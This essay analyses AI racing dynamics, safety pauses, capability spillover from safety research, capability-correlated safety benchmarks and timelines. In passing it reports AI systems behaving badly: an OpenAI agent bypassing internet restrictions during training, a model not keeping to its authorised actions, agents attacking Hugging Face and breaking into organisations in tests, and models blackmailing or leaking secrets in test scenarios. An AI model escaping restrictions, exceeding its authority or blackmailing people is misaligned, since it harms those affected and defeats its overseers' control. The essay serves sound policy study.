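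In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing more dangerous models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the racing models closely, because whether the company will pause now depends on how close its rivals are. A defender could say, perhaps correctly, that a company pausing without a lead would only let less careful rivals get further ahead, but if every company in a close race acts on that argument, none of them will pause.

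After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI behaved less like a company in a pure race. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

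OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

No law required these decisions, so companies will sometimes accept a substantial setback for safety while their rivals carry on. But the known losses were some weeks of work and a delayed product, while Gan's common rule would add more than four years. The companies also had selfish reasons to stop, because a model that attacks other businesses exposes its developer to lawsuits and frightens customers, whether or not it threatens humanity. They would have much less reason to pause over a danger that had not yet caused visible trouble.

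Between its two pauses, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk on its own scale. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities. Safeguards allowed the company to release a more dangerous model than it had before, which is what risk compensation would look like. Whether this made the public less safe depends on how well the safeguards work and whether OpenAI would have held the model back without them, and nobody outside the company can be sure of either.

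Companies have also said that they would slow down together. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its development of AI. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. One would expect this at intermediate levels of danger, where firms will hold back if they trust each other to do the same. But a company that meant to keep racing would also say this if it wanted good publicity. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). If those evaluators can see unreleased models and report what they find, rivals will be able to tell whether a company means to slow down.

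## Can safety research bring dangerous AI sooner?

A developer may respond to a safety advance by taking more risk, but safety research can also bring dangerous AI sooner when nobody's attitude to risk has changed. Researchers may learn something that helps people build more capable systems, which is called capability spillover. They may fix a fault that was delaying a release, so that the public gets a system with other, unnoticed faults earlier. They may also convince people that an unsafe system is safe.

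### Training on human ratings

Much of the argument about spillover concerns one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. At that stage it may respond to a question with more questions, because many documents contain lists of them. Developers then ask people to rate or compare its answers, and train a second model to predict the ratings. Finally, they have the language model answer many prompts and adjust it towards answers that the second model scores highly. A simpler alternative is imitation, in which people write good answers and developers train the model to produce similar ones.

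Paul Christiano worked on human feedback at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021. He saw it as a first step, because people can't reliably rate answers they don't understand. He hoped to move on to methods that need much of the same machinery but have AI systems help people judge the answers. He also thought that warnings about the limits of human feedback would persuade few people until somebody had implemented it and seen it fail.

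After ChatGPT's huge success in late 2022, critics argued that work on human feedback had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. Christiano replied in 2023 that training models to imitate human examples worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed human feedback once it mattered commercially. He also argued that safety researchers were too few, and too little focused on speeding up AI, to account for much of the field's progress. His "wild" guess was that his work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and had put him among the 100 people who sped up AI most, but not among the top 10.

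Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He saw human feedback as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. He thought that effect was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly because ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano argued that ChatGPT also differed in being easy to try and built for conversation, and that most people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He expected them to find out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

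Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, a figure Christiano could accept. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected a disproportionate share of the new money to go to companies trying to build AGI.

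Even a few weeks can decide whether a project was worth doing. Suppose, to invent a figure, that another year of preparation would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. If human feedback accounts for half of Habryka's estimate, it shortened preparation by four to eight weeks and so raised the risk by 0.08–0.15 points. Christiano's estimate of a few days would mean an increase of about 0.01 points. If the research itself lowered the risk by 0.05 points, it reduced the risk overall on Christiano's estimate but increased it on Habryka's.

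Safety research does less harm if others would have done it anyway, but it also does less good. If another company would have developed the method a year later, Christiano's team deserves only part of the blame for its commercial effects and of the credit for what people learned from it. In that case, the team contributed a year's head start on harder problems, which was worth less than Christiano had hoped. He wrote that most of the follow-up methods worked poorly with GPT-3 and became useful only with later models, so researchers could have waited. He had misjudged the model size the methods needed by a factor of about 100.

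Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, provided a rough test of how much training with human feedback mattered. It sometimes insulted and threatened its users. Habryka believed, based on another researcher's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, and he concluded that the alternatives didn't produce a viable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the training badly, since older models trained by imitation didn't repeat themselves as Bing did. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. Human feedback has since been widely adopted, which makes it hard to believe that the method added little, but also suggests that companies had strong reasons to develop it themselves.

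Someone in these debates raised the idea, without endorsing it, that safety researchers should leave such methods to companies and work on the problems the methods won't solve. That would reduce spillover, but Christiano warned that people who avoid anything commercially useful may end up doing no engineering at all, and then be unable to put their ideas into practice.

Training on human feedback can also make a model seem safer than it is. It discourages behaviour that looks bad to the raters, but some harmful behaviour looks fine to them. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without human feedback for comparison, and that using it makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. This helps researchers who look for such examples, but it doesn't help customers who see only the model trained on feedback.

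### Safety scores that measure capability

Test scores can mislead in a similar way. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether popular safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, mostly measure how capable a model is. If they do, a company can build a larger model and announce its higher "safety" score as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. As a capabilities score, they used the weighted combination of those scores that varied most between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the general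 tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knows everyday ethical norms | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Gives replies that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Resists prompts that people wrote to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
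| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks largely tracked the models' capability. But more capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge of weapons, so developers could not expect to solve those problems by making models larger.

The formula used to measure safety could matter as much as the research topic. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong. On the same questions, one had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other only 20.1%, because the first also rewards correct answers.

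A high correlation with capability suggests that a property will improve without special funding, and the researchers advised people to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve. The property can still be valuable, since more capable models may really understand ethics better. However, these correlations compare whole models, so we can't use them to tell whether a particular technique raised a score by making a model safer or by making it more capable. The models also varied enormously in size, which tends to strengthen any link with capability.

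Later work supports the warning but finds no single pattern. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents use harmful tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them intended to measure safety. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability than with scores on other benchmarks on the same topic. One measure of social bias, often the only one companies report for a new model, ranked models more as reasoning tests do. Tests of refusal did measure something distinct, and models better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

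Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that the link between safety scores and general capability could depend on the scoring formula, even within one benchmark. The models had to judge whether records of AI agents' actions were unsafe. Their average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a general knowledge test, but their accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have got an official score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets, more capable models tended to behave worse.

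These are small samples, and adding models can change the result. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two measures of safety among their first seven models, but 0.02 among 18 models. A developer who claims that a technique improves safety should therefore show that it raises a model's safety score while the model's general ability stays the same. Comparing benchmarks can't show how often misleading scores have led companies to release dangerous models.

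### When reliability decides the release date

Even honest and accurate safety progress may bring a release forward. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, made this argument about robustness research, which tries to ensure that a system keeps working in conditions that were absent from its training, such as a self-driving car's first snowstorm. He expected companies to use such progress mostly to deploy more AI more quickly.

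In the comments, Christiano suggested that this depends on how companies decide when to release a product. They might wait for a fixed level of reliability, or add up several qualities, such as reliability and speed, and release the product when the total is high enough. Suppose a system scores 84 for reliability, rising 2 points a year, and 50 for speed, rising 4 points a year. Researchers then add 3 points of reliability at once.

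| The company's rule | Release without the advance | Release with the advance |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability must reach 90 | After 3 years, with reliability at 90 | After 1.5 years, with reliability at 90 |
| Reliability plus speed must reach 152 | After 3 years, with reliability at 90 | After 2.5 years, with reliability at 92 |

Critch agreed that he was more or less assuming a fixed level of reliability, since he thought reliability was the main factor in real decisions about releasing technology. On that assumption, robustness research gets the same product to the public earlier, much as the careful developer in the previous section always ended up with a 10% risk. He thought such research did little directly for humanity's long-term fate, but he wasn't telling people to fear it.

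OpenAI's conduct in 2026 doesn't fit either rule neatly. Shelving the unreliable GPT-6.1 Astra looks like applying a fixed standard, but the restricted release of GPT-6 Astra looks more like balancing safety against usefulness.

Other commenters questioned whether the standard would stay where it was. Nisan expected companies to release systems with slipshod alignment if nothing better existed, and thought better techniques would make it legitimate to demand more of those companies. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, argued that robustness served Critch's own aim of helping society make demands of AI developers and enforce them. If a law required AI systems to be fair, for example, developers would need a way to train a system to be fair, and robustness to keep it fair in untested situations.

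In the example above, a regulator could respond to the advance by raising the required reliability from 90 to 93. The release would then come after three years, as it would have without the advance, but with a more reliable product. This is a good reply to Critch where a regulator exists and follows the research. Otherwise the company sets its own standard and will probably set it too low, because it would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

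### Problems that decision-makers overlook

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai extended this reasoning to much of technical safety. Some problems, such as a model that helps people build biological weapons on request, are "legible" to company leaders and policymakers, who are therefore unlikely to allow a release until somebody has solved them. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may go ahead without a solution. Dai's candidates include the possibility that AI systems will be bad at philosophy and lead people into lasting mistakes. Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed him, describes illegible problems as crucial issues that hardly anyone has noticed, but his argument depends only on whether the people who control the release have noticed them.

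Dai argues that solving a visible problem has little expected value and may do harm, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time for overlooked problems. Work on an overlooked problem doesn't hasten the release. He thinks making such a problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. Further work on it may then become harmful if other problems remain overlooked, so researchers should consider moving on.

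Some invented numbers show how much depends on whether companies wait. Suppose a safe outcome requires solving one visible problem and one overlooked problem before release. Without extra funding, companies would solve the visible problem in five years, and a funded project would solve it in four. Each year before release, there is a 10% chance that someone solves the overlooked problem. The funder could instead raise that chance to 15%.

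| What the funder supports | Chance of a safe outcome if the company waits | Chance if it releases in year four regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.0% | 0% |
| Work on the visible problem | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Work on the overlooked problem | 55.6% | 0% |

Work on the visible problem does harm only if the funder is more than 84% sure that the company would wait. Between 62% and 84%, it helps, but less than work on the overlooked problem. Below 62%, it helps more. Dai's advice about priorities can therefore be right even when work on the visible problem does no harm.

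Several commenters doubted that companies wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which its chatbot Grok had praised Hitler. Dai replied that his argument could be restricted to problems that are likely to delay a release. The argument still holds for those problems, but someone has to work out which ones they are. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a visible problem can delay a release. Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause suggests that a close race could weaken such restraint. For most problems, 84% confidence that every leading company would wait looks too high.

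People also disagree about which problems executives have noticed. Many engineers believe that executives still overlook the problems engineers work on, and that these will become obvious by the time companies are ready to release transformative AI. Those engineers could accept all of Dai's reasoning and carry on as before. Researchers may also need to solve a visible problem before they can make progress on an obscure one, an objection that Christiano's defence of human feedback suggests and Dai acknowledges. Dai would ask whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer to work on. A sceptical commenter answered that many problems may be neglected for good reason, so Dai's advice could lead scarce researchers into fruitless work.

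John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was less concerned about lost time. He thought people often solve visible problems in ways that make hidden ones worse, and gave human feedback as his main example. If he is right, delaying the release would not fix the hidden problems, and researchers would need a different technique.

The table also leaves out a possible benefit of earlier release, which is earlier experience. Christiano expects most effective safety work to come from people studying systems that are close to being dangerous. He also fears that holding back progress now would make later progress more sudden, because companies could catch up quickly by spending more. But developers can also learn a great deal before release from incidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face, although only wide use will show how the public misuses a new model.

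### Technical work that carries less of this risk

Safety research may hasten a model's release even if the property it improves has a low correlation with capability. In the *Safetywashing* results, more capable models were slightly worse at resisting malicious prompts, so a developer can't get this resistance just by building a larger model. But a company may need it before it can sell a model with dangerous skills. Similarly, techniques that remove knowledge about weapons make a model less capable in one respect, but may allow the company to release it.

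The safest technical projects don't make a product more useful, aren't something a company is waiting for, and could give a developer a reason not to release a model. Tests for unrecognised dangers often meet these conditions, as do experiments that produce a suspected failure on a small scale. They still carry some risk, because a developer may treat a test that finds nothing as proof of safety, or train a model to pass a published test without fixing the underlying fault.

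Christiano wanted researchers to build small, harmless examples of the failures that might eventually prove catastrophic, such as a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to cheat. Dai has reason to agree, because a convincing example would show executives and officials a problem they had overlooked, which is what Dai recommends. If they then refuse to release a model until someone fixes the problem, the company has its own reason to pay for the fix, and a charitable funder can spend its money on finding the next problem.

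## Can strategic work raise the risk?

Rozendal and colleagues, who made Convergence's case for strategy research in 2019, also listed three ways it could do harm: spreading dangerous information, confusing people and wasting resources.

Someone who maps possible catastrophes may discover a new one, and publishing it could give a malicious or careless person the idea. Opponents of a plan can also learn from the published version what to obstruct. Rozendal and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to point out in public that their goals conflict with someone else's, unless the other side already knows about the researchers and their plans. But if a plan is kept secret, outsiders can't find its mistakes.

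Bad research causes confusion when it makes good research harder to find. Analysts can also exaggerate how little anyone knows, which leads careful people to hold back while careless ones take the lead. Similarly, expensive safeguards may slow only the companies willing to adopt them.

Waste is probably the most common of the three harms. Rozendal and colleagues think it very likely that some strategy projects use money and talent that would have done more good elsewhere. But a wasted grant only loses the good the money would otherwise have done, whereas a bad law or a leaked plan can leave the world worse off than if nobody had done anything.

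The claim that general advice is safer than action seems right for a single report. But such advice can steer a whole field, and if it's wrong, many projects will go wrong together.

### Why the most optimistic person acts

Some actions happen if even one group decides to take them. Suppose several groups are each considering whether to warn a hawkish defence minister that AI could decide the next war. The warning might lead to better safety rules, or it might start an arms race. If one group goes ahead, it makes no difference that the others held back.

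Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that actions any one person can take alone happen too often, even if everyone wants what is best for the world. People misjudge an action's value in both directions, and the person who overrates it most is the one who acts.

In their model, each person's estimate is the true value *V* plus an independent random error. If *V* is negative, the chance that at least one of *N* people acts is

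1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*,

where *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is smaller than *x*. Suppose the warning has a true value of −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each group then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the warning worthwhile.

| Groups able to act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

Groups that read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them may be no more dangerous than two or three independent groups.

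The groups could share their reasoning, take a vote or defer to an institution with authority over the matter. If they can't communicate, each can require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when most possible actions have a value near zero, each of four people should act only if their own estimate is above about 1. By my arithmetic, that cuts the chance of the harmful warning from 50% to 9%, while an action with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time.

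The reverse problem occurs when any one party can block an action. If a treaty has a true value of +1 and all five governments must ratify it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly reject it. People working on AI policy may therefore launch too many campaigns on their own and reach too few agreements.

History gives some reason to doubt the advice to conform. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks like him began much of what people now regard as progress, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case against them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action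 so strongly that a bias towards it did some good.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often contain the damage. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new malaria drug does little harm, because later trials will probably reveal its side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI involves all three.

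By the same reasoning, the curse should be weaker for a proposed law, which committees and legislators can stop, than for a private warning to a minister. It should be stronger for developing AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may decide for everyone.

### Should rivals know who is ahead?

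In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies find it easier to hold back if they can see each other's progress, but in other models, seeing it can make them more reckless.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus precautions wins, then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

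Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. If a team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or the team takes full precautions if this comes to more than 1. Precautions therefore fall as enmity or the number of teams rises. They increase with *μ*, because cutting corners matters less when teams differ greatly in skill.

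The formulas for teams that know more give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Skill range (*μ*) | Nobody's skill known | Each knows its own | All skills known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk in this model is always lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. But real companies know something about their own abilities, so the practical question is whether they should disclose what they know. Disclosure makes disaster more likely in the first row and less likely in the second. Reducing enmity never raises the risk in this model or in Stafford and colleagues' model, so it is a safer aim than transparency for someone who can't estimate *μ*.

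Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. In their model of two states, the better performer is only more likely to win. If the states' performance differs by *d*, the leader's chance is

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the race's decisiveness. With *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

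When rival states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, since the laggard has little to gain by cutting corners on safety. If they are close, they cut corners to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure is usually safer than letting each state know only its own capability. The exception is a highly decisive race, where a tiny lead almost guarantees victory. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, disclosure becomes the riskier option when decisiveness exceeds about 6.

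Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics. In the late 1950s, the United States thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and hurried to build its own. They use this to show how secrecy can make a state that feels behind take more risks. But by 1961 the Americans knew that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4, and by 1965 they had built over 1,000, so they must have built nearly all of them after learning they were ahead.

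The atomic bomb is a better example, though an imperfect one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the British and American governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the Americans pushed ahead faster and more secretly. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which may also explain the change.

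Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead does more to decide the winner. Strategists who convince governments that a small lead in AI will settle everything could therefore make a race more dangerous, even if the claim is false.

### Chip prices, subsidies and shared knowledge

Governments could try to slow a race by making computing power more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which companies divide their computing power between performance and safety. In the model, a company is more likely to avoid disaster if it devotes more computing power to safety, and less likely as its system becomes more powerful.

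Three numbers decide whether a higher price helps: *α* measures how quickly safety improves with computing power, *β* measures the same for performance, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If the companies are identical, a price rise makes them safer only if

*θ* > *α*/*β*.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a company with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster responds to a price rise by halving both kinds of spending. If *θ* is 1.5, its chance rises to about 83%, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If *θ* is 0.5, its chance falls to 77%, because doing less safety work hurts more than having a weaker system helps. Someone who wants to tax chips to improve safety needs some idea of *θ*, but nobody has measured it for systems that might deceive the people checking them.

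Giving cheap computing power to a careful company can also backfire. A large enough subsidy lets that company win easily and still spend heavily on safety, but a small one may lead its rival to neglect safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a company that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often lowers overall safety. If the companies differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it can even be better to subsidise the less worried one, because it then feels less pressure to race. These results come from computer tests of many combinations of assumptions, not from a general proof. They also assume that even the careful company wants to win, and that it values safety only because a disaster would harm it.

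A leader could instead offer to share knowledge with its rival if the rival agrees not to race. *The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries. When winning is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose winning is worth 100, the shared knowledge is worth 20 to the laggard and lowers the leader's payoff by 10, and racing lowers the laggard's payoff by 2.

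- With a 40% chance of winning, the laggard expects 38 from racing, so it turns down the 20.
- With a 20% chance, it expects 18 and accepts. The leader accepts too, since it gives up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 20.
- With a 5% chance, the laggard would accept, but the leader won't give up 10 to avoid a loss of 5. The laggard still expects 3 from racing, so it races.

The pact doesn't need a court to enforce it, because the laggard can start racing again if the leader stops sharing. Because of that threat, sharing knowledge can work where a promise of money would not be credible. According to Stafford and Trager, the pact doesn't require perfect monitoring either.

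The proposed AI pact is modeled on the nuclear bargain overseen by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in which countries receive civilian technology in return for not developing weapons. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* reports a debate about whether that regime has done more harm than good, and the regime's critics object to this exchange. The problem would be harder for an AI pact, because the same training methods can improve both a medical assistant and a cyberweapon.

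Even a pause in development could raise the risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) separates the danger of using existing systems, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one. Suppose a year's pause gives researchers time to cut the danger of the next training run from 10% to 6%. If existing systems carry a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each month, the year adds about 2.4 points of risk, less than the 4 points removed, so the pause helps. At 0.5% a month, the year adds about 6 points, so the pause does harm.

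### Founding a company to make AI safer

People worried about AI risk have repeatedly founded companies to build advanced AI. OpenAI's founders expressed such worries when they set it up in 2015, and several of its senior researchers left to start Anthropic in 2021. Founding such a company is a strategic decision, even if most of its staff are engineers, because the founders are trying to change who leads the field and how everyone else behaves.

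They reason that someone will build the technology anyway, so it had better be someone responsible, which resembles a step on Bostrom's deliberation ladder. A careful company at the frontier can hire good safety researchers, study the most capable models and speak to governments with authority. If its safety practices work, rivals may copy them. Anthropic's supporters call this a "race to the top".

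Some of this has happened. Anthropic became a leading developer, and OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. But Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and its models broke into three organisations during tests. *Two Anthropics* describes Anthropic as "a frontier company with a research function" and argues that its purpose is contradictory, because to raise its rivals' standards it has to stay competitive at building the technology it calls dangerous.

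Critics also object that Anthropic sped up the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability, and draws people and computing power away from safety. *Racing to the Precipice*, which models an AI race, finds that adding a competitor usually raises the risk. Defenders reply that ChatGPT would have set off the race anyway, and that without Anthropic, fewer developers in the race would take catastrophe seriously. Some also share Christiano's worry that delay would have made later progress more sudden.

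Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading company would run a 20% risk of catastrophe if a more careful company were never founded. The careful company would run a 13% risk if it led, but competition from it would raise the risk to 23% if a rival led. Founding it lowers the overall risk only if it has more than a 30% chance of leading. If rivals also copy enough of its practices to bring their risk down to 21%, a chance above 12.5% is enough. Supporters and critics could therefore agree that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and still disagree about whether it should exist.

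Whether founding Anthropic raised the risk depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more cautious, or they might have lost the argument there. Its investors might have funded a less careful company, or no AI company at all. Some people believe that Anthropic's entry pushed investors towards newer developers such as xAI, and others think those developers would have started anyway once ChatGPT succeeded. The answer may also differ between companies. A new laboratory could help start a race in 2015, whereas one founded in 2021 was joining a field that already had well-funded competitors. Someone can therefore consistently think that founding OpenAI was a mistake and founding Anthropic was not.

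The unilateralist's curse is a reason for suspicion that doesn't depend on these details. Many people worried about AI could have tried to start a company, and those who did were probably among the most optimistic about what it would achieve. They also stood to become rich, a source of bias that Bostrom and colleagues' model leaves out. I think the case for founding Anthropic is reasonable but weaker than its founders are likely to believe, and it depends heavily on whether rivals copy its restraint as readily as its products. The promise to admit evaluators is weak evidence that they do. The evidence would be stronger if evaluators delayed a profitable release at one company and its rivals then accepted similar delays.

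## How does the time left change the comparison?

A project that takes ten years to produce results does nothing for safety if advanced AI arrives in three. But when the technology is far away, people may prepare for the wrong danger because they can't yet see what it will look like. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out how these considerations affect which work to do early and which to leave until later.

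### Early work and late work

Ord described people as nearsighted about the future, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe may find that AI wasn't the main danger, or that regulation mattered more. Other researchers might have solved the same problem anyway, or later tools might have made it much easier. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more if it is done later.

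There are often reasons to do work early, however. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, changing course does more good the sooner it happens. Training and political influence are also worth acquiring early, because people then have longer to use them. Ord thought that one early hour of recruitment might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to go through many stages, each of which must be finished before the next can start. Ord was least sure how much this mattered, since examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

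He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. With 25 to 35 years to go, he thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value, though these figures were guesses. He made an exception for early research that showed whether the danger was real or persuaded academics to take it seriously.

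This argument favours doing strategic analysis early, because it guides later work. It doesn't favour all strategic work over all technical work. A law written for one type of AI system can be as premature as an engineering technique, and training young engineers is worth doing early even though their work will be technical.

In a Future of Life Institute interview from about 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt said that our nearsightedness about the future applies to AI, since researchers might spend years making neural networks safe and then see AGI arrive on a completely different design. The interview suggested that if AGI was five years away, researchers should perhaps do only the most essential work, such as making systems more transparent, while thirty years would leave room for theory. Cotton-Barratt also thought people could influence near-term scenarios more, because they could better judge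 what those would look like. So someone who considers AGI within five years unlikely may still have good reason to prepare for it.

The record since then is mixed. The leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks, so no change of design has made earlier work on their safety obsolete. But although Christiano's work on successors to human feedback was aimed at the right kind of system, he was wrong about when it would be useful.

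### When the forecasts get shorter

Many developers now expect far less time than Ord assumed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Larsen and Dean (2026) evidently think an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves itself extremely quickly, could be close. Their proposal from the AI Futures Project, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimates that limits starting in January 2027 would delay it by about a year.

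Ord now leans toward longer timelines. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't lead to an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that there isn't enough evidence for anyone to be sure when AGI will arrive, and that people should plan their whole portfolio of work around that uncertainty.

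Short timelines weaken several of his earlier arguments for waiting. Investing money so that it buys twice as much labour in two or three decades doesn't help if advanced AI arrives in 2029. New students may not finish their training in time. Technical research becomes more attractive, because the systems it studies are probably similar to the ones that will matter.

Strategic analysis also loses value when little time is left. Rozendal and colleagues conceded that the case for acting on the current best guess gets stronger as an existential danger becomes more likely to arrive soon.

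An invented example shows how quickly the value falls. Ten analysts spend a year working out how to make the work of 100 other researchers 10% more valuable, and everyone follows their advice from then on. The study takes ten researcher-years and adds the equivalent of ten more in each later year.

| Time left when the study starts | Researcher-years gained | Researcher-years spent |
|---|---|---|
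| 30 years | 290 | 10 |
| 3 years | 20 | 10 |
| 18 months | 5 | 10 |

With 18 months left, the analysts would do better to join the other researchers. But if they did a shorter study that took one month and improved the field's work by only 1%, they would use about 0.8 researcher-years and gain about 1.4. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for long investigations much more than the case for quick advice.

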